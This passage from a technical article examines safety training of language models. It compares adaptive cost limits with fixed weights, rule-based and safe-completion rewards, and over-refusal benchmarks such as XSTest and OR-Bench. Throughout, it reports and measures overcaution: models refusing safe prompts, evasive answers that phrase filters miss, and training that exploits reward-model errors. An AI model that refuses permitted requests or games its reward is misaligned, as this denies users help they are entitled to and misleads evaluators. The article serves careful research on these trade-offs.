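| None, helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human rankings, after the repair | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Rule-based rewards greatly reduced over-refusal compared with human rankings, but they also let through more unsafe content. These numbers alone could mean that the model was only at a less strict point on the same frontier. In a more informative test with a smaller model, the researchers set the weights by hand to large values. The rule-based model was then about as safe as the one trained on human rankings but refused far fewer safe requests, which is a better trade-off. However, the rule-based models also had different examples in their initial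 fine-tuning, which may have contributed.

Grader quality also mattered. The smallest grader judged statements correctly 44% of the time and the largest 94%. With larger graders, over-refusal fell and safety stayed about the same. Training with small graders mostly made the model more likely to refuse. Using more safety prompts in training made the model safer but slightly increased over-refusal. Raising the share of prompts that called for a refusal also traded one kind of error for the other. In these experiments, a more accurate grader improved the trade-off between safety and over-refusal, while a stricter mix of prompts mainly shifted the balance between them.

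### Rewarding help within safe bounds

Rule-based rewards still sort requests into those the model should answer and those it should refuse. OpenAI later dropped this choice for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method that judges whether the response is safe instead of whether the request looks malicious. In initial fine-tuning, the model learns to choose between answering fully, giving only general guidance, and declining with a reason and alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

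helpfulness × safety,

where both scores range from 0 to 1. A serious violation has a safety score of 0, so it earns nothing however helpful it is. A blunt refusal is perfectly safe but also earns almost nothing, because it does not help.

Take the question about mixing cleaning products again. Suppose a direct answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, a careful answer 0.7 and 1, and a blunt refusal 0.1 and 1. Their rewards are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, so the careful answer has the highest reward. Under r − λc, a large enough λ could give the refusal the highest reward, but this reward has no λ, and among fully safe responses the most helpful one always gets the most.

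An overcautious safety score can still favour refusing. Yuan and colleagues count a response as helpful if it does what the user asked (direct helpfulness) or offers useful alternatives or a well-explained refusal (indirect helpfulness). If a harmless full answer scores 1 for helpfulness but only 0.6 for safety, a polite refusal with good alternatives, scoring 0.7 and 1, scores higher overall. Better refusals are useful, but they do not necessarily mean fewer refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for instance, deliberately keeps the boundary between answering and refusing and only makes the refusals more constructive.

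In one example for GPT-5, a user asked for technical details about igniting a compound used in fireworks. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave full calculations. GPT-5 declined to give them, pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers. This is safer if the user wants to build a weapon, but a professional planning a fireworks display gets less help than from o3. Whether it counts as over-refusal depends on whether GPT-5 could have given the calculations safely.

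To isolate the effect of the new training, the researchers trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one to refuse and the other to give safe completions. Both versions had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and the same other training data. The researchers also compared o3 with GPT-5, though those models differed in many other ways. They tested the models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses to each, and used a reasoning model to grade the responses for safety and helpfulness.

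In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training improved safety on prompts that could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose, while safety on clearly harmless and clearly malicious prompts stayed about the same. Across their experiments, the researchers also found that the remaining violations were less severe and that helpfulness rose substantially. This fits the view that a better signal can move the frontier. However, the safe-completion model also learned from different examples before reinforcement learning, so the reward may not account for the whole improvement.

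The two models' helpfulness averages may also cover different prompts, because the researchers included only safe responses. If the refusal-trained model gave its most detailed answers to risky prompts and the grader marked them unsafe, those answers would drop out of its average. Comparing helpfulness only on prompts where both models responded safely would avoid this problem.

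## How a frontier is measured across cost limits

A reported gain in the trade-off between helpfulness and harm can come from better training or from how researchers measured the result. Suppose a model trained with an adaptive multiplier lands above a curve of fixed-weight models. On the first view of the cost limit, adaptation has produced a better model. On the second, the curve probably has too few points, and on the third, the scores on the axes may be wrong. A single run cannot show which explanation is right, so researchers need to trace the frontier over a range of limits.

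### Running the sweep

The researcher first fixes everything the two methods share: the reference model, reward model, cost model, training prompts, optimiser, number of updates and KL strength β. The researcher then chooses a grid of settings, which for adaptive-multiplier training is a set of cost limits. These run from the average cost of a model trained only for helpfulness down to the lowest cost that training can reach.

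For fixed-weight training, the grid is a set of weights, and spacing them evenly works badly. Chittepu and colleagues proved that the effect of a small increase in weight depends on how much cost varies among the likely responses. Equal steps in weight can therefore produce very unequal steps in cost. A practical approach is to train at a few widely spaced weights, measure the resulting costs, and add weights between those whose costs are far apart.

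Each setting needs several training runs with different random seeds. The trained models then answer prompts not used in training, and the researcher plots each model's average cost against its helpfulness. The plot should use the measured cost rather than the cost limit, because otherwise a method that stays below its limit looks unhelpful when it is only cautious.

Joshi, Sun and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *MultiRisk*, which filters the outputs of a finished model by setting thresholds on scores such as unsafety so that each kind of risk stays within a budget. They prove that, under certain conditions, the unused part of each budget shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples used to set the thresholds. An older method, Learn Then Test, corrects for testing many thresholds at once, which can make it overly conservative. If a researcher compared the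 two methods at the same requested budget, part of any difference in helpfulness would come from how much of the budget each left unused.

The researcher then drops dominated points. One model dominates another if it is at least as helpful and no more harmful, and strictly better on at least one of the two. Before dropping any points, the researcher should average the results across seeds for each setting, because keeping only the best runs favors lucky ones. If results are normally distributed, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above. A method with more runs would therefore seem to have a better frontier than an equally good method with fewer.

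Researchers can compare methods at equal achieved cost, interpolating between neighbouring points where necessary. They can also measure the dominated area, the part of the plot where at least one of a method's models is as good or better on both axes. This area summarises a whole frontier in one number, but it depends on how many points the frontier has and which corner of the plot they measure from.

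### One adaptive run against a coarse grid

The borderline question about cleaning products shows how a coarse grid can mislead. Suppose a researcher uses the same invented scores and β = 1 to train three models: one with a fixed weight of 0, one with a fixed weight of 2, and one with an adaptive multiplier and a limit of −0.61. Suppose also that all three runs reach their theoretical optimum.

| Run | Average cost | Average reward |
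|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight, λ = 0 | 0.66 | 2.82 |
| Adaptive, τ = −0.61 | −0.61 | 2.03 |
| Fixed weight, λ = 2 | −2.33 | 0.65 |

A straight line between the two fixed-weight models gives a reward of 1.90 at a cost of −0.61, so the adaptive model appears to be 0.13 better at that cost. Comparing dominated areas exaggerates this lead. Measured from the corner where cost is 1 and reward is 0, the two fixed-weight models together dominate an area of about 2.9, while the adaptive model alone dominates about 3.3.

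Now the researcher adds a fixed weight of 1. That run produces the same model as the adaptive one, with a cost of −0.61 and a reward of 2.03, so the gap at equal cost disappears. The area for fixed weights rises to about 4.65, well above that of the single adaptive run, although neither method is better. The first comparison favoured adaptation because the frontier curves between widely spaced points. Fixed weights come out ahead in the last comparison because they have three points instead of one. The Safe RLHF sweep is open to the first error because its weights are widely spaced.

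### How each axis can mislead

A model's average reward on hostile or borderline prompts may not show whether it also refuses harmless ones. In the earlier example with borderline and ordinary prompts, a model trained at λ = 2 refuses the borderline prompts but still gives the soup recipe, while a model trained at λ = 4 refuses everything. On a test with only borderline prompts, both models get a reward of 0 and a cost of −3. Adding ordinary prompts separates them, but the first model's average reward then depends on the mix, and is 1.5 if half of the prompts are ordinary and 2.7 if nine tenths are. Reporting results separately for the two kinds of prompt avoids this problem.

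Win rates and ratings depend on the judge. In LARA's study, GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the dedicated reward and cost models. Chittepu and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT merges the two qualities.

Such merging can hide a trade-off. Suppose a judge gives every response the average of its true helpfulness and true harmlessness on both scales. A model with true scores of 8 for helpfulness and 4 for harmlessness then gets 6 on both, as does a model with 4 and 8. A third model with 7 on both keeps its scores and appears to dominate the first, even though the first is more helpful. This could be why GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly changed with λ when LARA chose among complete responses. But with three methods that apply the score while the model is still writing, GPT-4o-mini's harmlessness ratings did improve as λ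 rose.

Chittepu and colleagues recommend using dedicated models to judge the trade-off, with GPT as a supplementary measure of overall quality. But the low correlation does not prove that the dedicated models are accurate. The research group that built them also built BeaverTails, the dataset Chittepu and colleagues used to train their reward and cost models, so the two pairs of models may share some errors. Human ratings of a sample of responses would help show which scores to trust.

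Scoring the results with the reward model used in training overstates helpfulness, because training favours responses that this model overrates. Suppose its score is the true helpfulness of a response plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Choosing the highest-scoring of 20 responses raises the average score by about 2.6, but only half of that gain, 1.3, is true helpfulness, and the rest is error. A method that optimises harder can gain more from such errors and look better on the plot. The same applies to cost, so two models with equal scores from the training cost model may not be equally harmful.

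### Equal distance and equal effort

Runs that end at different distances from the reference model lie on different curves, even if every score is accurate. On the cleaning-products question, the best model with β = 1 and λ = 1 has an average cost of −0.61, a reward of 2.03 and a refusal rate of 16%. With β = 0.1 and λ of about 0.61, the best model has the same cost, but its reward is 2.19 and it almost never refuses. Under the weaker KL penalty, the model can replace nearly all of its refusals with careful answers, and its KL divergence from the reference model rises from 0.12 to 0.58.

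To check whether a weaker KL penalty explains a gain, the researcher can sample responses from each trained model and average ln π(y | x) − ln π_ref(y | x), which estimates the KL divergence. If the divergences differ, the researcher can adjust β and retrain to match them. A weaker penalty also lets training exploit errors in the reward model more, so a gain that comes with a larger divergence needs confirmation from an independent scorer.

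The two methods should also receive the same computing budget. A researcher who tries six step sizes for λ and then trains one adaptive model has used seven runs, and should allow seven for fixed weights. Because average cost generally falls as the weight rises, a fixed-weight search can halve the range of candidate weights with each run. Starting from a range of 0 to 10, five runs narrow it to a width of about 0.3. That may still be too coarse where cost changes quickly with λ, but this search is a much stronger baseline than five weights chosen in advance.

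### Tests that count over-refusal

XSTest, one of several public tests that measure over-refusal directly, contains 250 safe prompts, 25 of each of ten types. Some use violent-sounding words in a harmless sense, such as "executing a plan", while others mention violence in a safe setting, such as a video game. Others concern historical events, definitions of sensitive terms, or private details of fictional characters. Röttger and colleagues also wrote 200 unsafe prompts by making small changes to the safe ones, for example asking how to kill a person instead of a Python process. Without the unsafe prompts, a model that complied with everything would get a perfect score.

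Refusals can be concentrated in certain types of prompt, which the overall rate doesn't show. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the safe prompts in 2023, but 52% of those about fictional characters' private details. Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts with a safe setting. The test is also small, so a model that refuses none of the 250 prompts could still have a true refusal rate of up to about 1.2% on similar prompts, at 95% confidence.

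XSTest soon became too easy for newer models. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) noted in *OR-Bench* that Llama 3 70B answered nearly all of its questions properly. They built a much larger test by having a language model write harmful prompts and rewrite each one into five safe prompts that might still trigger a refusal. Three other models then voted on whether each new prompt was safe. The resulting test has 80,000 safe prompts in ten categories, including violence, privacy and hate, plus 600 toxic prompts to catch models that comply with everything.

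About 1,000 of the safe prompts form a hard subset, which Cui and colleagues chose because several leading models had refused them. Refusal rates on this subset are therefore useful for comparing models, but they greatly exaggerate how often an ordinary user would be refused. Some of the 80,000 safe prompts may also be mislabelled, because the voting models passed 16% of toxic prompts as safe. If 10% of the rewritten prompts were toxic, which is more than Cui and colleagues believe, then 1.8% of the prompts that passed would be toxic. That is about 1,450 prompts, more than the number in the hard subset. Models are especially likely to refuse toxic prompts, so some may have ended up in the hard subset, where refusing them would be correct.

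Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between how often a model refused toxic prompts and how often it refused the hard safe ones. Claude models were the safest and over-refused the most, while Mistral's models accepted most prompts of both kinds. Later versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo over-refused less but were also less safe. These results show that models tend to trade one error for the other. They don't locate a frontier, because the models differ in size, data and training, and the curve Cui and colleagues fitted follows the average model, not the best ones.

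Research in 2026 still uses these tests, often in combination. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) uses the hard subset of OR-Bench and the benign half of JailbreakBench, which mirrors the format of its harmful half. It also uses school mathematics problems to check that ordinary ability has not suffered. This check is useful because XSTest and OR-Bench contain only prompts that sound sensitive, so they would miss a model that refused ordinary requests. Jordan pooled 5,914 benign prompts from existing over-refusal tests.

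### Whether the scoring catches evasive answers

In XSTest, two people labelled each reply and counted any direct attempt to answer as full compliance, even if it was inaccurate or irrelevant. The labels can therefore identify a reply that only suggests alternatives, but not a vague or useless answer that stays on the subject.

Automatic scoring is cheaper but often cruder. Cui and colleagues searched replies to the full set of 80,000 prompts for typical refusal phrases, and used GPT-4 to judge replies to the hard and toxic prompts. On samples, the two methods differed by 2.4% for a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1.2% for Llama 3 70B. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes filtering for rejection words as standard practice and attributes it to Röttger and colleagues, although Röttger and colleagues' own results came from human annotation.

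*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) instead uses OR-Bench's classifier, which labels each reply as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal. Both kinds of refusal count towards the over-refusal rate. The table shows how each method would probably label four replies to the question about killing a Python process.

| Reply | XSTest annotators | Phrase filter | Three-way classifier |
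|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to help | Full refusal | Refusal | Direct refusal |
| Only suggests restarting the computer | Full refusal | Answer | Indirect refusal |
| Declines, then gives the command | Partial refusal | Refusal | Depends on the judge |
| Discusses processes but gives no command | Full compliance | Answer | Depends on the judge |

Phrase filters are a particular problem when comparing training methods. If training under a tight cost limit makes a model evasive instead of openly refusing, the filter will count fewer refusals and the model will appear to have improved. The small differences that Cui and colleagues found do not rule this out, because the models they sampled had not been trained under such a limit.

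Model judges also disagree. When Jordan had two GPT models label 2,490 prompts, they agreed on 92.0%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, which come from different developers, agreed on only 75.9% of a separate set of 399. The sets differ, so the comparison is not exact, but models from one developer may also share mistakes, in which case their agreement overstates their accuracy. Jordan counted a reply as a refusal only if judges from two different model families agreed. This reduces false alarms but can miss evasive replies that only one judge flags. Jordan recorded blocks by the providers' filters separately.

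### Current rates

Small open models still over-refuse often after some kinds of safety training. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models with three methods. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate example replies. Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning adds an explanation of why each request is safe or harmful. ORPO trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The table shows how often the trained models gave harmful replies on two sets of harmful prompts, and how often they refused safe XSTest prompts.

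| Model | Training | Harmful replies, StrongREJECT | Harmful replies, WildJailbreak | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Supervised | 34.3% | 47.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With reasoning | 6.7% | 45.3% | 42.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ORPO | 1.2% | 21.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Supervised | 31.0% | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | With reasoning | 7.9% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | ORPO | 0.0% | 3.4% | 31.6% |
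| Qwen3 8B | Supervised | 7.4% | 35.3% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | With reasoning | 4.3% | 36.6% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | ORPO | 3.8% | 18.8% | 32.0% |

For Llama, ORPO dominates both other methods, with fewer harmful replies and fewer unnecessary refusals. For Gemma, reasoning and ORPO are both on the frontier, but how many more harmful replies come with fewer refusals depends on the test of harm. Training with reasoning let through about 8 points more harmful replies than ORPO on StrongREJECT and 35 points more on WildJailbreak.

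Nguyen and colleagues counted over-refusals by string matching, which may miss some refusals from a model that explains its decisions, because it may phrase them differently. Their 95% confidence intervals are typically about 6 points either way for the higher over-refusal rates. These intervals come from resampling the evaluation results, so they do not show how much the rates would vary if the models were trained again. None of the three methods uses a cost limit.

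Leading commercial models have much lower rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results on harmful and benign requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The models answered the requests through Anthropic's API with no system prompt, and also with the system prompt used on Claude.ai. A response counts as harmless if it does not facilitate the requested harm.

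| Model | Harmless responses, no system prompt | Over-refusal, no system prompt | Harmless responses, Claude.ai | Over-refusal, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 0% | 99.53% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 0.59% | 99.20% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 99.54% | 0.59% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% | 0.03% | – | – |

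The system prompt increased both harmless responses and over-refusal in every model tested with and without it, so it moved the models along a trade-off without any change to their training. It also changed their ranking. Without the system prompt, Claude Fable 5.1 had the lowest share of harmless responses of the five models. On Claude.ai, its share was level with Claude Fable 5's within the margin of error, and it refused fewer benign requests. A comparison of training methods therefore has to use the same system prompt throughout.

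The harm scores also depend on how graders treat partial refusals. Without a system prompt, most of the gap between Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 came from questions about illegal substances. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to name a dose for injection but explained how to make injecting safer. Anthropic grades such procedural detail strictly, and flagged even many responses that actively discouraged drug use. A grader who valued harm-reduction advice could have put Fable 5.1 at a different point on the plot.

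Low refusal rates in conversation do not show how a model will behave as an agent, when it carries out tasks with tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model rarely refused benign requests. In coding and computer-use tests run without Anthropic's extra production safeguards, it helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model tested, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

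These commercial results cannot be used to compare adaptive multipliers with fixed weights, because developers mostly do not disclose how they train their models. Anthropic, for example, describes Fable 5.1's training after the initial stage only as post-training and fine-tuning towards the values in its constitution, and does not say whether it used a cost model, a limit or a multiplier.

### A checklist for a fair comparison

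1. Start constrained and fixed-weight training from the same reference model, with the same reward model, cost model, optimiser, prompts and number of updates.
2. Give each method the same total number of runs, including those spent on tuning step sizes, starting values and ceilings for λ.
3. Choose limits and weights that cover the same range of achieved cost, and fill large gaps before claiming that one curve is above the other.
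4. Train several seeds at each setting, average them before dropping dominated points, and report how much they vary.
5. Match the runs' KL divergence from the reference model, or report it for each run.
6. Score the responses with people or models that played no part in training, and check that the judge can tell helpfulness from harmlessness.
7. Report refusals separately for harmful prompts, safe prompts that sound sensitive, and ordinary prompts.
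8. Count evasive answers and partial refusals as well as open refusals, under one system prompt and with any external filters recorded separately.
9. Compare helpfulness at equal achieved harm, with confidence intervals, and give the dominated area only alongside the full plot.

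## Whether some trade-offs are out of reach of any fixed weight

A fixed weight can replace a cost limit only if some weight produces the same model. The theorem that Huang and colleagues use guarantees such a weight when training can produce any distribution over responses. Ramirez and colleagues object that training a neural network is not a convex problem, so for some limits no suitable weight may exist. Adjusting the weight could then make the model jump from answering borderline questions to refusing them, without giving the careful answers in between.

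### A limit that no weight can match

Ramirez and colleagues illustrate this by minimising cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2. Cos x stands for lost performance and sin x for cost. As x rises, cos x falls and sin x rises, so the best choice is the largest x that satisfies the limit. When ε = 0.6, this is x ≈ 0.64, where cos x = 0.8.

Fixed-weight training would instead minimise cos x + λ sin x, which equals 1 at x = 0 and λ at x = π/2. Its second derivative, −cos x − λ sin x, is negative throughout, so the curve is concave and its minimum is always at an end. If λ is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x = 1 exceeds the limit. If λ is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where sin x = 0 is far below the limit but cos x is 1 instead of 0.8. If λ is exactly 1, both ends are minima.

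The usual formula for the multiplier, λ* = ε/√(1 − ε²), gives a weight of 0.75 for ε = 0.6, but minimizing the weighted sum with this weight does not find the constrained optimum. The sum is 1 at x = 0, 0.75 at x = π/2 and 1.25 at the constrained optimum, which is the highest value in the range and therefore the worst point for the weighted sum.

A plot with cost on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical shows the general rule. All models with the same r − λc lie on a straight line of slope λ, and training at that weight amounts to finding the highest such line that still touches an achievable point. Across all weights, the points these lines touch form the convex envelope, which has the shape of a string stretched tightly over the top of the achievable points. If the frontier dips below this envelope, no weight selects the models in the dip. A cost limit can still select them, because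 training then maximises reward only among models whose cost is within the limit.

*Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) demonstrates the rule on two test curves. On the curve with a dip, the weighted sum selected only points on the envelope, while other ways of combining the two objectives reached the interior. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a developer cannot easily check for a dip in advance. Checking would require knowing the curve around the limit, which means solving the constrained problem first.

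### Why the multiplier needs damping

An adaptive multiplier does not find these points automatically. In the cosine example, training moves x away from the constrained optimum even when λ is exactly right, because that point is a peak of the sum being minimised. With the plain update, x either oscillated around the solution or stopped at one end of the range. Ramirez and colleagues found the right x at every limit they tested, but only after damping the multiplier:

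λ_new = max(0, λ + α · v + ω · (v − v_previous)).

Here v is the current cost minus the limit, and ω is the strength of the damping. Suppose α = 0.1, ω = 0.5 and v has just fallen from 1 to 0.6. The plain update would add 0.06 to λ. The damped update also subtracts 0.2, so λ falls by 0.14 even though the cost is still over the limit. Stooke and colleagues' proportional term works the same way, and it stopped costs from swinging in simulated robots.

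Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025) prove in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* that damping also lets training settle at points where the plain method cannot. They compare damping with an older technique, the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a penalty proportional to the square of the violation. The two methods can take identical steps when the requirement is an exact target. Their steps may differ when it is an upper limit, but under standard conditions both can settle at the same solutions.

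At the optimum for ε = 0.6, the ordinary sum has a second derivative of −1.25 and the squared penalty adds 0.64ω, so any ω above about 1.95 turns this point from a maximum into a minimum. For ε = 0.8, ω has to exceed about 4.6. Ramirez and colleagues used the equivalent of ω = 12, which is enough for both. In a real problem, the developer does not know the solution and so cannot calculate the threshold. Setting ω very high to be safe can slow convergence.

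The proof also assumes that the model takes one step for each update of λ. If it takes several steps between updates, only the first benefits from the damping, and the rest use the ordinary sum with λ frozen. PPO often takes several steps on each batch of responses, so the guarantee may not hold for Safe RLHF even with a damped multiplier. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend using the augmented Lagrangian directly in such cases.

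*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* applies a related correction to both the language model and the multiplier. It proves that the final model converges to the best model within the limit, or to one close to it if the network cannot represent the best model exactly. This addresses the oscillation but does not make new trade-offs reachable, because the frontier over all possible distributions has no dip.

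### A careful answer that no weight selects

The same geometry can arise with refusals. In the earlier question about mixing cleaning products, suppose the reward model gives the careful answer a reward of only 1.2 instead of 2, perhaps because the answer leaves out details the user wanted. The direct answer still has a reward of 3 and a cost of +1, the careful answer still has a cost of −1, and the refusal still has a reward of 0 and a cost of −3. The table shows their scores, r − λc, without a KL penalty.

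| λ | Direct answer | Careful answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | 1.95 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.2 | 3 |

The careful answer scores higher than the refusal only when λ is below 0.6, and higher than the direct answer only when λ is above 0.9. It therefore never has the highest score, and at λ = 0.75 the highest-scoring response switches from the direct answer to the refusal.

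Training under a cost limit of −1 would not favor the careful answer either, because the limit applies to the average cost. The careful answer meets the limit exactly and earns a reward of 1.2. The direct answer breaks the limit and the refusal earns nothing, but a model that gives each half the time also has an average cost of −1, and its average reward is 1.5. To beat this mix, the careful answer would need a reward above 1.5, as it had in the earlier example. Whether it can do so depends on the reward and cost models rather than on the choice between a weight and a limit.

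Random choice removes the dip in general. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that the achievable averages form a convex shape if a policy, the rule that decides how to respond, may choose at random. If the policy must be deterministic, weighted sums can miss some of the best trade-offs. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that an optimal policy never needs to mix more deterministic policies than there are objectives, so two are enough for reward and cost.

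In theory, every limit has a matching weight again, but users may not like the result. Half of the people with a legitimate question get no help, and the other half get an answer that the cost model counts as harmful. Users can also easily get around the refusals by asking again, since someone who asks three times has an 87.5% chance of getting the direct answer at least once. The average cost per reply is still −1, but it no longer measures the risk from a persistent user.

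A KL penalty preserves some careful answers. With the earlier reference model, which answers carefully 30% of the time, and β = 1, a weight of about 1.2 meets the limit of −1. The trained model then answers directly 34% of the time, carefully 31% and refuses 34%. With β = 0.1, the weight needed to meet the limit is about 0.8, and careful answers fall to 3%, with the rest split evenly between direct answers and refusals. A single weight meets the limit in each case, as the theorem guarantees, but careful answers remain only because the reference model already gave them.

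Developers may also want a model to treat the same request the same way every time. *Divide and Conquer* (2024) notes that safety, accountability and interpretability are common reasons to prefer deterministic policies, and that the frontier of such policies may have dips. For a single prompt, forbidding random choice would make the careful answer the best response under a limit of −1. Across thousands of prompts, it would change little, because the model could always answer half of the borderline questions directly, always refuse the other half, and get the same averages as choosing at random.

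### Scoring each response

Yuan and colleagues use the product of helpfulness and safety as a reward, and this kind of score can favour the careful answer despite a dip in the frontier. Rescaling the rewards above gives the direct answer, the careful answer and the refusal helpfulness scores of 1, 0.4 and 0, and rescaling the costs gives them safety scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. The direct answer and the refusal then both earn 0, while the careful answer earns 0.2. Mixing the direct answer and the refusal still earns 0, because the product is calculated for each response before averaging.

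The survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) recommends Tchebycheff scoring for frontiers with dips. This method measures how far each objective falls short of its ideal value and minimises the largest weighted shortfall. The ideal here would be a reward of 3 and a cost of −3. With equal weights, the largest shortfall is 4 for the direct answer, 3 for the refusal and 2 for the careful answer, so the careful answer wins. If the rule applied to averages instead, a model that answered directly three times in seven and refused otherwise would have a largest shortfall of about 1.7, which beats the careful answer's 2. Tchebycheff scoring can therefore reach points in a dip, but it protects careful answers only if it applies to individual responses. Taking a maximum also creates sharp corners that slow down gradient-based training.

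### Gaps in trained networks

A trained network might have a dip that the theory rules out when all distributions are allowed. Averaging the parameters of two networks does not generally average their behaviour, so a network may be unable to represent the mixture that would fill the dip. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains language models to write database queries under constraints, concludes, much as *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* does, that the resulting gap is small if the network can closely approximate every possible policy. The flexibility of large language models suggests a small gap, but it does not show how close ordinary training comes to the optimum.

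Most of the experimental evidence comes from multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks at once. Researchers in this field have developed specialised optimisers that rebalance the tasks during training, and argued over whether these beat a fixed weight for each task. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues ran one of the most careful comparisons in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022). They trained 54 models to translate English into both French and Chinese, one for each combination of nine fixed weightings and six learning rates. They then compared the best of these with models trained using five specialised optimisers.

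Every specialised method gave results on the frontier already found with fixed weights. In most runs, the weights these methods were supposed to adapt barely changed. With French and Romanian, a fixed weighting of roughly 30 to 70 gave the best test results on both languages, ahead of the specialised methods. On CityScapes, a set of street scenes, fixed weights again formed the frontier. On CelebA, where a model recognises 40 facial attributes, fixed weights had an average test error of 9.23%, compared with 9.35% and 9.53% for two specialised methods.

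Xin and colleagues also explain how earlier studies could have reached the opposite conclusion. Trying only three learning rates, a common practice, made results vary six to seven times as much as changing the random seed did. A poorly tuned baseline can therefore make another method look better than it is, and repeating the runs with new seeds would not reveal the problem. Published error rates for fixed weights on CelebA ranged from 8.71% to 9.99%, a wider spread than the differences between methods in Xin and colleagues' own tests.

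These results make large gaps less likely, but they don't rule them out. The specialised methods are not designed to meet a stated limit, so they might miss a dip. The experiments also used supervised learning, and Xin and colleagues leave open whether reinforcement learning behaves the same way.

*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian et al., 2023) shows that some trade-offs can be out of reach of any fixed weighting even in very simple networks, in this case linear networks whose tasks share one narrow layer. If the layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the network can do its best on every task at once, so there is no trade-off. If it has only one unit, the achievable results form several curved surfaces, and balanced solutions can sit in the valleys where these surfaces meet, which no weighted sum can reach.

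One study tested this on three tasks that involve predicting forces in a robot arm. It fitted 100,000 networks with randomly chosen task weights, and the results clustered around solutions that favoured one or two tasks. A large region of balanced solutions stayed empty, although two specialised optimisers reached it. So a finer grid of weights does not always fill a gap in the range of trade-offs.

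In their linear model with a one-unit layer, fixed weights reach the whole frontier if reversing the signs of some tasks' best predictions can leave no two of them negatively correlated. This is always possible with two tasks, because reversing one removes any negative correlation. A gap in this setting therefore needs at least three tasks, whereas a cost limit usually involves only two objectives. Language models are not linear, so they may still have a gap, but the clearest theoretical example does not apply directly to a single cost limit.

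Hu and colleagues do not dispute Xin and colleagues' experiments, but argue that existing theory fails to explain why fixed weights work so well in modern networks. *AutoScale* (2025) also notes that fixed weights can miss solutions in theory but often match or beat the alternatives in large experiments. As a remedy, Hu and colleagues propose training two networks and choosing between them at random for each input. The average results then lie on the straight line between those of the two networks, which fills any dip. For a safety-trained assistant, this could mean switching between a permissive model and one that refuses.

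### Evidence from language models

No one appears to have demonstrated such a gap in training a language model to be both helpful and harmless, though several papers assume one exists. *ParetoHqD* (2025) mentions that frontiers with dips "may arise" when developers train for several preferences at once. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, argue that no single fixed weighting can find the best trade-offs in reinforcement learning for language models.

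Lu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with three objectives: accuracy, short answers and clear reasoning. They compared a method that adapts the weights with three fixed weightings. With Qwen3-8B and the GRPO optimiser, the adaptive method was at least as good as the fixed weightings on every measure. It averaged 83.6% accuracy, 650 tokens and a clarity score of 0.98, while the fixed weightings had accuracies of 83.0% to 83.6%, used 831 to 861 tokens and scored 0.948 to 0.960 for clarity.

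A dip cannot explain this result. If a model maximises a sum with positive weights, no other model can beat it on one objective and at least match it on the rest, because the other model would then have a higher sum. The fixed-weight runs probably stopped short of their optimum. As further evidence, the weighting meant to favour short answers produced slightly longer ones than the weighting meant to favour accuracy. Lu and colleagues also tested their methods on writing secure database code, but security there means resisting attacks on the database, so those tests provide little evidence about refusals.

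The same reasoning applies to Dai and colleagues' comparison of Safe RLHF with seven fixed weights. Models in a dip in the frontier have less reward than the straight line between the fixed-weight models on either side, but their adaptive run seemed to do better than the fixed weights. If that advantage was real, it came from how training went rather than from a trade-off that fixed weights cannot reach.

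A dip could show up as a sudden jump in cost when the weight changes slightly. Across Huang and colleagues' eight fixed weights, average cost fell in moderate steps, with no obvious jump. But careful answers could still be disappearing, because in the example with a KL penalty, average cost also changes smoothly with the weight while refusals replace direct answers.

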